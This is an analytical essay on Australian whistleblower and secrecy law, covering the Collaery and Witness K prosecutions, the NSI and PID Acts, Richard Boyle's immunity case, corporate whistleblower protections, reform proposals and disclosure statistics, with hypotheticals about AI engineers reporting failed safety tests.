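The ACT Court of Appeal's judgment in *Collaery v The Queen (No 2)* (2021) sets out the five charges against Collaery. All five rested on section 39 of the Intelligence Services Act 2001, which makes it a crime to communicate ASIS information without authority.

1. Conspiring with Witness K, between about December 2008 and May 2013, to communicate ASIS information to the government of Timor-Leste.
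2. Communicating ASIS information to Emma Alberici of the ABC's *Lateline* on 3 December 2013.
3. Doing the same with Peter Lloyd of ABC News Radio on the same day.
4. Doing the same with Connor Duffy of the *7.30 Report* on 4 December 2013.
5. Doing the same with Marian Wilkinson and Peter Cronau of *Four Corners*.

The judges remarked that it was hard to tell exactly which information each charge was about. Prosecutors had not specified it, and Collaery had not asked them to.

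The Court of Appeal gave the maximum penalty as ten years in prison. But Parliament raised it from two years to ten only in 2014, according to *A Secretive State* (Hardy, 2019). The first four alleged offences came before that change. Courts do not normally apply a heavier penalty to earlier conduct, so Collaery probably faced a maximum of two years on each of those four.

Section 39 is aimed mainly at intelligence officers, but it also covers anyone who learned the information through a "contract, agreement or arrangement" with ASIS, wording that fits a technology supplier as well as a lawyer. Collaery said in 2015 that a lawyer who takes on an ASIS officer may first have to sign an acknowledgement of the agency's secrecy provisions, including section 39. The published reasons do not identify which arrangement prosecutors relied on, but a signed acknowledgement of this kind seems most likely.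 If so, the approved way for an ASIS officer to get legal advice also exposed the lawyer to prosecution.

Whistleblower law did not protect Collaery. As Hardy explained, the PID Act covers public officials but not a private lawyer who passes on what an official has disclosed. Lawyer-client confidentiality did not help him either, because it protects what lawyer and client tell each other and gives the lawyer no right to repeat it to journalists.

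The case is a limited guide to the risks other lawyers face. Prosecutors alleged that Collaery agreed to pass one client's secrets to another client, a foreign government, and then discussed them on national radio and television. They did not charge him with advising Witness K. A lawyer who gives confidential advice and helps a client approach the watchdog is at much less risk under section 39. But that lawyer's office, including other clients' files, could still be searched, and the lawyer might well prefer different work. A conviction could also have ended Collaery's career, since the Court of Appeal recognised that it might raise questions about his fitness to practise.

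### How the NSI Act works

The case of Simon Lappas, the analyst who tried to sell secrets to a foreign power, led to the National Security Information (Criminal and Civil Proceedings) Act 2004 (NSI Act). In 2001 the government won public interest immunity over key documents, and the judge permanently halted one charge because Lappas could no longer get a fair trial on it. Ministers feared having to choose between revealing secrets in court and giving up prosecutions. They asked the Australian Law Reform Commission for advice but introduced a bill five days before the commission's report was due. The bill gave more power to the Attorney-General, although the commission wanted judges to have more discretion (Pender (2021), in *Witnesses J, K*).

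Public interest immunity had kept much of McBride's evidence out of court altogether. Under the NSI Act, a court can instead let the defendant and the jury see the material but keep it from the public. In 2019, Hardy expected the Act to stop Collaery from learning all the details of the evidence against him. But in 2021 the Court of Appeal recorded that he and his lawyers had received all the relevant information.

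The procedure has four steps.

1. A prosecutor or defendant who expects to reveal national security information must tell the Attorney-General. In Collaery's case the prosecutor did this in August 2019.
2. The Attorney-General can issue a certificate that forbids disclosure, and did so that September. Until the court holds its hearing, the certificate is conclusive evidence that disclosure would be likely to harm national security.
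3. The court holds a closed hearing. It weighs the risk to national security, the defendant's right to a fair hearing and anything else it considers relevant, and it must give the greatest weight to the first.
4. The court makes an order that permits or restricts disclosure, which the prosecutor, the defendant or the Attorney-General can appeal.

### What the two sides wanted kept secret or open

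The Attorney-General highlighted the passages in the prosecution's evidence that he wanted kept from the public. Collaery eventually accepted that most of them should stay secret. He asked for evidence to be heard in open court only on whether six claims were true. Those claims are still redacted in the published judgment. Under either side's proposal, the court would have heard significant parts of the evidence in closed session, although campaigners called the dispute a fight over a "secret trial".

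To convict Collaery, prosecutors had to prove that at least some of what he had told people was ASIS information. They accepted that some of it was true, but the government did not want to say publicly which parts, because doing so would have confirmed an intelligence operation.

Mossop considered evidence from seven witnesses for the Attorney-General and ten for Collaery, including Gusmão and José Ramos-Horta, another former prime minister of Timor-Leste. In June 2020 he ruled for the Attorney-General. He thought the risk to national security was real, though "neither immediate nor catastrophic". He also argued that the law against disclosing a secret would be much weaker if the state could punish the disclosure only by confirming the secret in public, a point of principle that critics of the ruling seldom answer.

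### The Court of Appeal's ruling in 2021

Three appeal judges overturned the order on 6 October 2021. They agreed with Mossop on several matters, accepting that publication carried some risk and rejecting Collaery's argument that Australia had already confirmed his claims through its press release, its statements to the International Court of Justice and the charges.

The Court of Appeal thought Justice Mossop had probably given too much weight to the risk to national security, even though the National Security Information Act required him to give it the greatest weight. The court called the government's evidence "replete with speculation" and found that it gave no specific basis for expecting significant harm.

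Against this, the judges weighed public confidence in the courts, and they considered the danger of damaging it "very real". Their main reason was that an open trial protects against political prosecutions by letting the public compare the evidence with the decision to prosecute. This was especially important here because the Attorney-General had consented to the charges. The judges also considered that, if Collaery were convicted, clients and colleagues might judge him differently depending on whether he had acted out of conscience or for money, and closed evidence could stop them from finding out.

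Collaery's win on appeal was incomplete because the judges sent the case back to Mossop to decide whether to admit the Attorney-General's "court only" evidence, meaning material for the judge that the defence could not see. The Canberra Times reported that Mossop agreed in March 2022 to consider the evidence. He appointed a special advocate, a lawyer who would argue for Collaery's interests, but the case ended before he decided whether the evidence changed the result.

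### Why the reasons took more than two years to appear

In October 2021 the Court of Appeal published only a summary of its decision. The government asked for redactions to the full reasons, and the judges refused most of them. The government then sought permission to appeal to the High Court, which heard the application in April 2022 and paused it until Mossop had dealt with the secret evidence.

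After the government changed in 2022, the new Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, withdrew the High Court application but asked the Court of Appeal to reconsider the redactions. By then the case was over, and the only remaining dispute was how much of the judgment the public could read. Two of the three appeal judges had also retired, which The Canberra Times gave as another reason for the delay. Chief Justice Lucy McCallum agreed to some redactions, and the court published the reasons on 9 January 2024, 27 months after the decision (Human Rights Law Centre's *Collaery secrecy saga ends, underscoring the need for transparency, whistleblowing reform* (2024)).

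In 2022, readers could learn that the government had lost the argument over secrecy, but not how weak the judges had found its evidence.

### Witness K's sentence

Witness K indicated in August 2019 that he would plead guilty, and formally did so in June 2021. He admitted one count of conspiring with Collaery to breach section 39, a summary offence that a magistrate can hear without a jury (Human Rights Law Centre's *Sentencing of Witness K a dark day for democracy in Australia*). On 18 June Magistrate Glenn Theakston gave him a three-month suspended sentence and ordered him to be of good behaviour for 12 months. SBS reported that the magistrate took Witness K's old age and illness into account, so a younger officer could not count on the same leniency.

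Witness K's sentence made it harder to explain why the case against Collaery should continue. Kim Carr, a Labor senator, asked the chief federal prosecutor, Sarah McNaughton, how the prosecution could still be in the public interest. She answered that the evidence she had seen and the seriousness of the alleged conduct justified it, according to The Canberra Times.

### The end of Collaery's case

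On 7 July 2022 Dreyfus discontinued the prosecution under section 71 of the Judiciary Act, which allows the Attorney-General to end a federal prosecution. *Mr Bernard Collaery* (2022), a joint statement by the Minister for Foreign Affairs and Dreyfus, cited national security, the national interest, the proper administration of justice and Australia's relationships with its close neighbours. The last reason presumably referred to Timor-Leste. Two years earlier, Collaery's witnesses had told Mossop that the prosecution was harming relations with Timor-Leste and that dropping it would help.

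Dreyfus called the case exceptional and said that the balance of interests in a prosecution "can change over time" (The Conversation). He did not say that the former Attorney-General had been wrong to consent to the charges, and he kept to the policy of neither confirming nor denying the operation.

The trial would have started that October and run for four to five weeks. Gilbert + Tobin, the law firm that defended Collaery, cited a report that the federal government had spent A$4.42 million on outside lawyers for the two prosecutions by March 2022. That figure excludes the courts' costs and the last months of litigation. Collaery's lawyers worked for free. A defendant paying for a comparable team through four years of hearings could easily have run out of money long before trial.

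### The case for protecting intelligence operations

The government had reasons for secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment. Foreign agencies share intelligence with Australia on the understanding that it will keep their secrets, and Mossop accepted evidence that they would lose confidence if ASIS could not protect its own. He also saw a limited risk that a hostile service could learn more by combining the six matters with other fragments, a method known as mosaic analysis. A policy of neither confirming nor denying works best when a government applies it consistently, because if it denies only the false stories, people can infer that the others are true.

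Mossop also found that hearing evidence in open court would encourage people to disclose secrets as publicly as possible, because the government would be reluctant to confirm what they had said by prosecuting them. This is plausible, but the Court of Appeal did not think it outweighed the case for an open trial.

Collaery maintained that Witness K had not revealed operational techniques or names and never would. Collaery's own interviews are harder to defend on this point. If his account was accurate, he told a television audience that Australian spies had worked alongside an aid project, which could make other governments suspicious of genuine aid workers. But if anyone decided to use an aid project in that way, the danger began with that decision.

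The prosecution did not have to prove in either case that the disclosures did damage. As the Court of Appeal described it, the section 39 offence depends on where the information came from and how the person learned it.

### What an observer could learn from the two cases

Witness K was convicted of agreeing to inform a foreign government. The charge did not involve the complaint about his promotion that he took to the watchdog, so his conviction is weak evidence that going to the watchdog is pointless. A better reason for pessimism is that he may have had no lawful way to report the bugging to anyone who could stop it. Collaery said that ASIS had no procedure for whistleblowers at the time, and that such a report would have implicated the agency's head and the responsible minister. The case is therefore a warning mainly to people who lack a safe official channel.

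Collaery's case shows how heavily a prosecution can burden someone whom no court has convicted. He was 77 when it ended, eight and a half years after the searches and four after the charges. According to the Human Rights Law Centre, the Court of Appeal had to cancel hearing dates because the Attorney-General did not act quickly enough to bring Collaery's new barrister into the national security procedures. Witness K's guilty plea spared him a trial, but he still waited seven and a half years after the searches to be sentenced.

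The two outcomes also suggest that holding out can help a defendant, since Witness K pleaded guilty and has a conviction, while Collaery fought the charges and has none. But Collaery could hold out only because he had free lawyers and an election brought in a new government. That government dropped his case but let McBride's prosecution continue, and McBride went to prison. A potential whistleblower has no good way to predict which case a future Attorney-General will find exceptional enough to drop.

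Publicity also matters, because a prosecution can hardly deter people who have never heard of it. Pender compares Collaery's case with that of Witness J, an intelligence officer who sent classified information to his own agency through insecure channels during a mental health crisis. All sides agreed to complete secrecy under the NSI Act. Witness J pleaded guilty, was sentenced in 2019 to two years and seven months, and served 15 months. Even the ACT minister responsible for the prison did not know about the case, and it can have deterred few people outside his agency until journalists uncovered it. The Collaery case became famous, partly because the government fought so hard to keep it closed. In 2022 Dreyfus ordered a review of the NSI Act, and the INSLM's *National Security Information (Criminal and Civil Proceedings) Act 2004* attributes the review to public disquiet over all three prosecutions.

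Lawyers are the group most likely to have changed their behaviour, since few can have expected that they might be prosecuted for acting for a spy. The record contains no count of those who turned such clients away. A large commercial firm and several of Australia's leading barristers were willing to defend Collaery for free, so the prosecution did not frighten the whole profession. Their task was safer than his, though, because they joined a famous case with the court's knowledge. The next person in Witness K's position will need a lawyer who is willing to listen in private before anyone else knows there is a case.

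## Australian statutes on disclosure and how they have changed

The PID Act could not help Witness K because Parliament passed it in 2013, after the events behind his conviction, and it does not protect disclosures made before it took effect. Someone in his position today would have to pass a series of tests to be protected. The Federal Register of Legislation (2023) gives the wording of these tests after the 2023 amendments, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide of June 2026 describes them in much the same way.

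### Who counts as a public official

The Act covers current and former public officials. A contractor's employee counts as a public official only if they provide services, directly or indirectly, for the purposes of the government contract. For example, if an AI developer supplies the Department of Defence with a model that sorts maintenance reports, the engineers who adapt the model for Defence are public officials under the Act. It is less clear whether a colleague who trains the company's general models and has never worked on the contract is also a public official, because that depends on how broadly "indirectly" is interpreted.

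People who work on government grants do not count as public officials under the Act. A university group that tests AI models with a federal research grant would normally be outside the Act, even if it learned of serious wrongdoing inside an agency. An agency's authorised officer can choose to bring someone with inside information under the Act by giving them a written notice that treats them as a public official.

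### What conduct the Act covers

The wrongdoing must be by an agency, a public official or a contractor. A contractor's conduct counts only if it is connected with entering into or carrying out the contract. The list of wrongdoing is fairly broad and includes negligent administration, waste of public money and misconduct in scientific evaluation or advice.

These are all things that people or organisations do, so a model's dangerous behaviour alone would not be enough. The engineer on the Defence contract would have to point to something like a manager hiding a failed test from the department. Many serious safety failures probably involve such conduct, but the Act might not cover an employee who could report only that the model was unpredictable. If a minister knew about the problem and decided to use the model anyway, disagreement with that decision would not count either.

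The Act also excludes most personal grievances at work, including disputes about promotion. Witness K's original complaint to the watchdog, as Collaery described it, would probably be excluded now. A report that combines a grievance with evidence of wrongdoing still qualifies, so an officer in his position would be better off reporting the bugging as well.

### Whom to tell first

A supervisor who receives a first report must pass it on to an authorised officer. An official who distrusts the agency can report to the Ombudsman instead, but the Ombudsman's office will usually consider referring the report to that agency unless doing so would be clearly inappropriate. The office reasons that the agency has the records and staff, and is best placed to protect the whistleblower from reprisals. An official can also report suspected corruption directly to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

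A report can be spoken or anonymous, and it need not mention the Act. But it is not a public interest disclosure if the official makes it as part of their ordinary work. The Ombudsman gives the examples of people who work in fraud control or protective security. AI safety testers could easily have the same problem, because reporting failures is their job. A routine test report, however alarming, would probably not be protected, and the tester could not later rely on it to justify going to the press. The Ombudsman advises people in such jobs to state clearly that they intend to make a public interest disclosure.

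The Act also punishes reprisals with up to two years in prison, including reprisals against someone a manager only suspects of planning to report. Courts can order compensation or reinstate a dismissed employee, and applicants normally do not have to pay the other side's legal costs.

### Going outside government

An external disclosure depends on an earlier investigation being late or inadequate. The Ombudsman or the IGIS can extend the usual 90 days for an investigation, so a whistleblower who discloses after 90 days may still be too early. According to the Ombudsman's guide, an investigation is likely to be inadequate if the investigator was biased or ignored important evidence that was reasonably available. But a whistleblower cannot call the response to an investigation inadequate to the extent that it consists of action by a minister.

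An external disclosure can go to anyone except a foreign public official, so the Defence engineer could not use this route to tell a member of the US Congress or a foreign government body that tests AI models.

The Act lists 11 factors for the public interest test, including any failure to deal with the wrongdoing and the confidentiality of information from foreign governments. Unlike the NSI Act, it does not give priority to national security, so a disclosure that carries some risk to defence may still pass the test. It also means that the official must guess how a court might balance the factors years later.

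An official who has already reported internally must still show exceptional circumstances to make an emergency disclosure before the investigation ends. The Ombudsman gives the example of an investigation that is taking too long given the risk to someone's safety.

### The exclusion of intelligence work

Intelligence information includes the technologies and methods that an intelligence agency uses, or is developing, to collect and analyse information. This would easily include an AI model built for that purpose and most detailed accounts of how it fails. The definition also covers Department of Defence material that might reveal a program under which a foreign government provides restricted access to technology. That might well include an American model supplied to Australia through a military partnership.

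Someone with a concern about an intelligence agency must take it to that agency or to the IGIS. The Act does not protect an external disclosure if any of the conduct disclosed relates to an intelligence agency, even if none of the information is sensitive. An emergency disclosure can concern such conduct but cannot include intelligence information. In theory, an official could warn the public about an imminent danger created by an intelligence agency without revealing any intelligence information, but it is unclear what such a warning could contain.

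The exclusion for an intelligence agency's "proper performance" of its functions would be hard to apply in a case like Witness K's, where the dispute would be over whether the operation was proper. The reasonable-belief test should protect some honest mistakes by an officer who reports internally, but it is less certain how far it protects someone who misreads a phrase as vague as "national economic well-being".

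These limits are easiest to defend if the IGIS is independent and competent, because its staff can examine secrets without spreading them. But if the IGIS gets a case wrong, the Act gives the officer no protected way to tell the public.

### How a court handles a claim of immunity

Section 23 of the Act is fairly favourable to a defendant. An official who claims the immunity must point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that it applies, and the prosecution must then prove that it does not. The court pauses the main case and hears the claim separately. Prosecutors cannot use what the official says in that hearing as evidence against the official, except in a case about whether it was false. Under section 24, the immunity overrides other federal laws, including secrecy offences, unless a later law expressly provides otherwise.

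McBride withdrew his claim before a court could apply these rules, so the main test of the immunity became the case of Richard Boyle.

### Richard Boyle and the meaning of "making" a disclosure

Boyle was a debt collection officer at the Australian Taxation Office. According to AAP's *Investigating not covered by whistleblower law*, he had discovered that staff were instructed to use harsher tactics against individuals and small businesses, including ordering banks to hand over money, sometimes without the taxpayer's permission. He made an internal disclosure in October 2017. Prosecutors alleged that he later sent photographs to a lawyer through ProtonMail, an encrypted email service.

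Richard Boyle faced 66 charges in 2019, according to Mondaq's *No criminal conviction for ATO whistleblower Richard Boyle*. Prosecutors later reduced these to 24. Austin, Chand and Wright reported that the remaining charges carried up to 46 years in prison. Boyle claimed immunity at a hearing in October 2022, and Judge Kudelka of the South Australian District Court rejected the claim in 2023.

Three judges of the South Australian Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed his appeal in 2024. They held that the immunity from liability "for making" a public interest disclosure does not cover acts done to prepare one. The Human Rights Law Centre's *South Australian Court of Appeal rules whistleblowers have no immunity* summarises the ruling as giving whistleblowers no protection from criminal, civil or administrative liability for gathering evidence. An official who makes a lawful report can therefore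 still be imprisoned for collecting the evidence behind it.

Boyle then asked the High Court to hear the case. In *Boyle v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor* (2024), the court refused on 7 November because his appeal did not have sufficient prospects of success. The Court of Appeal's reading is not formally the High Court's own, but courts in other states normally follow an appeal court's reading of a federal statute unless they think it plainly wrong, so the ruling matters beyond South Australia.

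Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges in May 2025, as Robbie (2025) reported in *‘Urgent law reform’ needed as former army lawyer and whistleblower loses appeal*. On 28 August, the court gave him a 12-month bond and recorded no conviction. The sentence was far lighter than he could have received under the original charges, but it came more than six years after he was first charged. LSJ's *Is it possible to make a public interest disclosure*, a legal update for lawyers, says the misconduct he exposed was serious and his disclosures were ultimately vindicated. Neither gave him immunity, because the dispute was about how he had prepared his report.

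### Why the ruling matters to anyone who needs evidence

In theory, the ruling should do little harm, because the Act makes the agency responsible for investigating. An official can describe a document, say where it is and let an authorised officer retrieve it. The ruling also protects third parties. If the immunity covered preparing a disclosure, any official with a suspicion could copy other people's tax records or large numbers of secret files and claim protection afterwards.

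A whistleblower may have good reasons to want copies of records. A hostile manager can delete a record or suspend the whistleblower's computer access. An investigator who receives an allegation without documents may dismiss it too quickly. Without copies, the whistleblower will also find it hard to show that an investigator ignored evidence, and so to justify going to the press.

AI work could make this worse, because the evidence of a safety failure is often a set of test logs that few people outside the team could find or interpret. An engineer who gives an authorised officer the date and reference number of a failed test is relying on the Act as the court interprets it. If she first exports the logs to her own laptop, the export may be a separate offence or a breach of contract. The risk is greater for classified logs, because copying them can itself be a secrecy offence. The same reasoning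 suggests that a successful PID claim might not have defeated McBride's theft charge, which was about taking the documents.

SBS reported that a 2025 ruling allows whistleblowers to make a public interest disclosure using information they obtain through discovery, the exchange of documents between opponents in a lawsuit. This helps only people who are already in court.

### Reform since the prosecutions

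Parliament passed the first round of PID amendments in 2023, shortly before the new anti-corruption commission opened. The Attorney-General's Department said they implemented 21 of the 33 recommendations from Philip Moss's official 2016 review. The Parliament of Australia's *Public Interest Disclosure Amendment (Review) Bill 2022* (2022) summarises the changes, which took personal workplace grievances out of the scheme, strengthened remedies for reprisals and removed the PID Act's own general secrecy offence, which was separate from those in the Criminal Code.

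The Human Rights Law Centre's *Whistleblowing amendments an important first-step* found that the amendments made progress on five of the 21 reforms that the Centre and two partners had proposed, four of them only in part. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 58, 2022–23*, a briefing for members, called the drafting on workplace grievances convoluted. The amendments also did not solve the problem in Boyle's case.

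The government promised a second round of reforms to make the Act simpler. In *Consultation on stage two public sector whistleblower reforms*, Attorney-General Rowland said in 2025 that the government would introduce a package by the end of the year. The Attorney-General's Department's *Public sector whistleblower reforms* (2025) set out a draft bill that would create a Whistleblower Ombudsman inside the existing Ombudsman's office. The consultation drew 16 submissions. Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society submission* (2025) accepted that the bill could significantly improve protection, but argued that it did not yet offer a system that whistleblowers could trust.

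The Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill, introduced by independent senators, would have set up a separate agency to enforce the protections and help people make disclosures. A parliamentary committee had recommended such an authority in 2017 (Conventus Law's *Introduction of the Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025*). The bill lapsed with the old Parliament in July 2025 and returned to the Senate's agenda two days later (Parliament of Australia's *Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* (2025)). In August 2025 a Senate committee recommended against it, partly because the agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators (Accounting Times' *Whistleblower protection authority shot down by Senate committee* (2025)). Duplication is a fair concern, though an agency with no other duties might be less inclined than the Ombudsman to send a report back to where it came from.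 The government responded to the committee on 2 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia's *Government Response* (2026)).

The government completed a separate review of secrecy offences in 2023, and the INSLM's 2024 review called for a test of real harm. The 2026 repeal bill would tidy the law considerably, but it would matter much less to people in defence work if the general offences for classified documents stayed unchanged.

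The monitor also recommended changes to the NSI Act, and in January 2024 the Human Rights Law Centre urged the government to adopt them and reform the PID Act. The monitor can only advise, so these recommendations don't change the law until Parliament acts.

Some newer measures apply only to particular sectors. The Point's *NDIS whistleblowers gain stronger protections under new laws* (April 2026) reported new protections for people who expose wrongdoing in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. The Human Rights Law Centre welcomed them but complained that a patchwork of laws was silencing whistleblowers and confusing organisations.

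Other legislation points towards more secrecy. In November 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let the Defence Minister or senior public servants declare any Australian land, sea or airspace a "defence security zone". The Point's *Controversial Defence Bill passes the Senate amid crossbench fury* (2026) described harsh penalties for protesters and journalists. The article is openly hostile to the bill, and The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws.

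| Measure | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| PID Act, with the 2023 amendments | Law |
| General secrecy offences of 2018 | Law |
| Disability-scheme protections | Law |
| Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026 | Bill; no known record that it has passed |
| Second round of PID reform, with a Whistleblower Ombudsman | Government draft from 2025; no known record of its introduction in Parliament |
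| Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025 | Bill; a Senate committee recommended against it, and there is no known record of a final vote |
| The monitor's proposals on secrecy and the NSI Act | Recommendations |
| Defence security zones | Passed by the Senate; due before the House of Representatives from 23 November |

### The separate regime for company employees

Part 9.4AAA of the Corporations Act 2001 protects people who report wrongdoing in companies, whether or not the company works for the government. The current version, which Parliament passed in February 2019, also requires public companies and large private ones to have a whistleblower policy, according to Mondaq.

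Current and former employees qualify, as do a company's suppliers and their staff. An outside evaluator that an AI developer pays to test its models would probably count as a supplier. The Act applies to both foreign and Australian corporations, and a report can concern a related company. An employee in Sydney could therefore report a decision made by an American parent company.

The report must concern "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs or circumstances" that the employee has reasonable grounds to suspect. This expressly includes conduct that represents a danger to the public, even if it breaks no law. That helps AI staff, because few laws specifically forbid releasing a dangerous model.

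The employee can report to a director, a senior manager, the company's auditor or someone the company has authorised to receive reports. They can also report directly to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, or the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers. Neither regulator specialises in AI. The Act also protects a conversation with a lawyer about how these rules apply.

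An employee can disclose information to a journalist or a member of parliament in two ways. The first, a public interest disclosure, must meet these conditions.

1. The employee has already reported the matter to ASIC, APRA or another federal authority named in regulations. A report to the company alone is not enough.
2. At least 90 days have passed, and the employee has no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is dealing with the matter.
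3. The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that going further would be in the public interest.
4. After the 90 days, the employee has told the regulator in writing that they intend to do so.
5. They reveal no more than the journalist or member of parliament needs to understand the wrongdoing.

The other route, an emergency disclosure, has no waiting period. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a substantial and imminent danger to someone's health or safety, or to the natural environment. They must still report to a regulator first and give written notice before making the emergency disclosure. The PID Act, by contrast, allows an official to skip the first report in exceptional circumstances. Both corporate routes protect disclosures only to professional journalists and to federal, state and territory members of parliament, so neither would protect an engineer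 who posted her warning on social media.

Treasury was reviewing this regime in 2026. Tse reported that August that an accounting body wanted a single authority and greater incentives for whistleblowers (*Whistleblower protections need 'rethink' with greater incentives, support*, 2026).

### When a company does defence work

The Criminal Code treats a government contractor's staff as Commonwealth officers if they provide services under the contract. An engineer working for an AI developer on an Australian defence project can therefore commit the same secrecy offences as a public servant. She may also be able to choose between two whistleblower statutes.

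The PID Act is the safer choice for classified information. It expressly overrides other federal laws, and the Criminal Code makes a disclosure that complies with the PID Act a defence to the general secrecy offences. The engineer could tell an authorised officer at the Department of Defence that her employer had falsified a test and would have a strong claim to immunity.

It is much less clear whether the Corporations Act would protect her if she took the same classified information to ASIC or a journalist. The Act gives immunity from "any civil, criminal or administrative liability" for making a qualifying disclosure, which on an ordinary reading includes liability for secrecy offences. Parliament also enacted the current version after it created the 2018 secrecy offences, so it must have known about them.

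The arguments against a broad reading are at least as good. The Corporations Act has no clause like section 24 of the PID Act, and the Criminal Code's defences do not mention the Corporations Act. The PID Act also bars all officials, including contractors' staff, from taking intelligence information to the press, but the corporate rules contain no such exclusion. Under a broad reading, an engineer working for a contractor could avoid the bar by reporting to ASIC and waiting 90 days. A court would probably hesitate to conclude that Parliament intended this. No court is known to have ruled on the point, so an employee who relied on the broad reading would be taking a serious risk.

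Gathering evidence is legally risky under both statutes. The corporate immunity also covers liability for "making" a disclosure, so a court could easily apply the reasoning in Boyle's case to an engineer who copied her employer's files.

The hardest case is a danger that goes beyond the contract. Suppose the engineer discovers, while testing a model on a classified project, that its safeguards fail in a way that also affects the version sold to the public. The PID Act may not cover the company's decision to keep selling that version, because the decision has little to do with carrying out the Defence contract. The Corporations Act covers danger to the public, but her evidence is classified. She could still report the part of the problem that concerns Defence and hope the department warns others. If a colleague without access to the classified project independently found the same failure in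 the public version, that colleague could report it under the Corporations Act without revealing secrets.

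## Counts of disclosures and leaks before and after prosecutions

If the prosecutions changed how federal officials behave, the change might show in the number of disclosures they make under the PID Act. That number fell sharply after the 2018 charges, but it fell less in Defence than in the rest of the government, and much of the overall drop came from the postal service. The way agencies count disclosures also changed more than once.

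### The Australian figures

The Ombudsman collects figures from every federal agency for each financial year, which runs from July to June.

| Period | Disclosures across government | Defence | Intelligence agencies | IGIS | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 737 | 156 | 7 | 7 | Prosecutors charge Witness K and Collaery (June 2018) |
| 2018–19 | 457 | 128 | 1 | 5 | Police arrest McBride (September 2018) and search the ABC (June 2019) |
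| 2019–20 | 359 | 118 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | |
| 2022–23 | 249 | not shown | not shown | not shown | Dreyfus drops the Collaery case (July 2022) |
| 2023–24 | 243 | not shown | 7 | 1 | PID amendments take effect (July 2023); Mossop sentences McBride (May 2024) |
| July–December 2025 (six months) | 106 | 15 | 0 | 2 | High Court refuses to hear McBride's appeal (October 2025) |

The total for 2019–20 is the sum of the agencies' entries. The table omits 2020–21, 2021–22 and 2024–25, so it does not show exactly when the later part of the fall happened. It also includes only one year from before the charges, and that year's count may have been unusually high.

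### Why the numbers fell after 2018

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Part 5 Public Interest Disclosure Scheme*, a chapter of the 2018–19 annual report, attributed most of that year's fall in disclosures to Australia Post, the government-owned postal service. Australia Post's disclosures fell from 246 in 2017–18, as listed in the Ombudsman's *Appendix 1*, to 49 a year later, which accounts for 70 per cent of the drop across government.

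The Ombudsman had also advised agencies to count only the disclosures they assessed as meeting the Act's test, instead of everything they received, and the column heading in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Part 7 Appendices* for 2018–19 changed accordingly. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the change in counting. But the number of disclosures that failed the test fell only from 354 to 342, and the Ombudsman concluded that people were in fact making fewer disclosures. The office suggested that clearer agency websites might have discouraged people whose complaints did not fit the Act. None of its explanations involved the prosecutions.

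Comparing agencies is a better test. If the charges against McBride frightened people, his colleagues in Defence should have reacted more strongly than staff elsewhere. The Tax Office is also worth separating out because Richard Boyle worked there before prosecutors charged him in 2019. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Part 7—Appendices* gives the figures for the third year.

| Agency | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 2019–20 | Change over two years |
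|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 156 | 128 | 118 | −24% |
| Australia Post | 246 | 49 | 29 | −88% |
| Tax Office | 44 | 35 | 15 | −66% |
| All others | 291 | 245 | 197 | −32% |

After the police searches of June 2019, the number of internal disclosures in Defence fell by 8 per cent, while the number in the "all others" group, the agencies unconnected to any of these cases, fell by 20 per cent. This is fairly good evidence against a large chilling effect on internal reporting in Defence in those two years.

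Fear seems more likely to explain the fall in disclosures at the Tax Office. Boyle had reported internally before prosecutors charged him, so his colleagues had more reason than McBride's to be wary of the official scheme. But disclosures at the Department of Home Affairs fell more steeply over the same period, from 29 to six, without a comparable prosecution. Counts this small swing widely for local reasons, such as a bad manager or a dispute over rosters.

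The comparison could also miss a deterrent effect, because most disclosures in Defence allege maladministration or a breach of some law, and few are likely to involve anything a newspaper would print. Someone reporting a rigged tender has little reason to take McBride's case as a warning. An officer with evidence of a war crime might, but a handful of such people could stay silent without visibly changing a count of 118.

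### The break in 2023

The amendments of July 2023 make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. They removed most personal grievances from the scheme and let an authorised officer refer a disclosure for investigation under another law. Both changes should have reduced the count, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Public Interest Disclosure Scheme 2023–24 Annual Report* (2024) shows that it barely changed. The number of disclosures that met the test fell from 249 to 243, and the number that failed it rose from 439 to 444.

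In 2023–24, agencies turned away 157 disclosures because they were personal grievances. Some would have qualified under the old rules. If all of them had, the total would have been 400, so reporting may well have risen on a like-for-like basis. The Ombudsman warned that the data might be incomplete because agencies did not have to say whether the disclosures they redirected had met the test.

Publicity is a likely cause of any rise. Enquiries to the Ombudsman about the scheme rose from 192 to 374 in a year, and visits to its web pages more than doubled. Many of those enquiries came from agencies trying to understand the new rules. One small agency had thought the Act was for members of the public to complain about its work.

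McBride went to prison about six weeks before the end of the 2023–24 financial year, so any effect of the sentence would appear in later figures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Public Interest Disclosure Scheme Biannual Report July* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, counts 497 decisions on whether to allocate a disclosure for investigation, and 106 disclosures that were allocated. Doubling these figures to represent a full year gives 994 decisions and 212 allocations, compared with 684 decisions and 212 allocations in 2023–24. More people were trying to use the scheme after the sentence, but about the same number were getting an investigation.

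That makes it unlikely that people generally became less willing to speak up, but the extra people may not be the ones who matter here. About a fifth of the refusals were because the person was not a public official, and the Ombudsman thought awareness of the scheme had grown faster than understanding of it.

Defence's figure of 15 for the half-year covers only disclosures allocated for investigation under the PID Act. Defence declined to allocate another 50, and across government the Defence Force Discipline Act was one of the two laws to which agencies most often redirected disclosures. Adding the 50 gives 65 in six months, or about 130 a year, so reporting has probably not collapsed from the 118 recorded in 2019–20. The earlier figure left out disclosures that failed the Act's test, so the two figures are still not comparable and do not show whether Defence staff now report more or less.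 One of the allegations among the 15 was of fabrication or deception in scientific research, the category that would best fit a falsified AI test.

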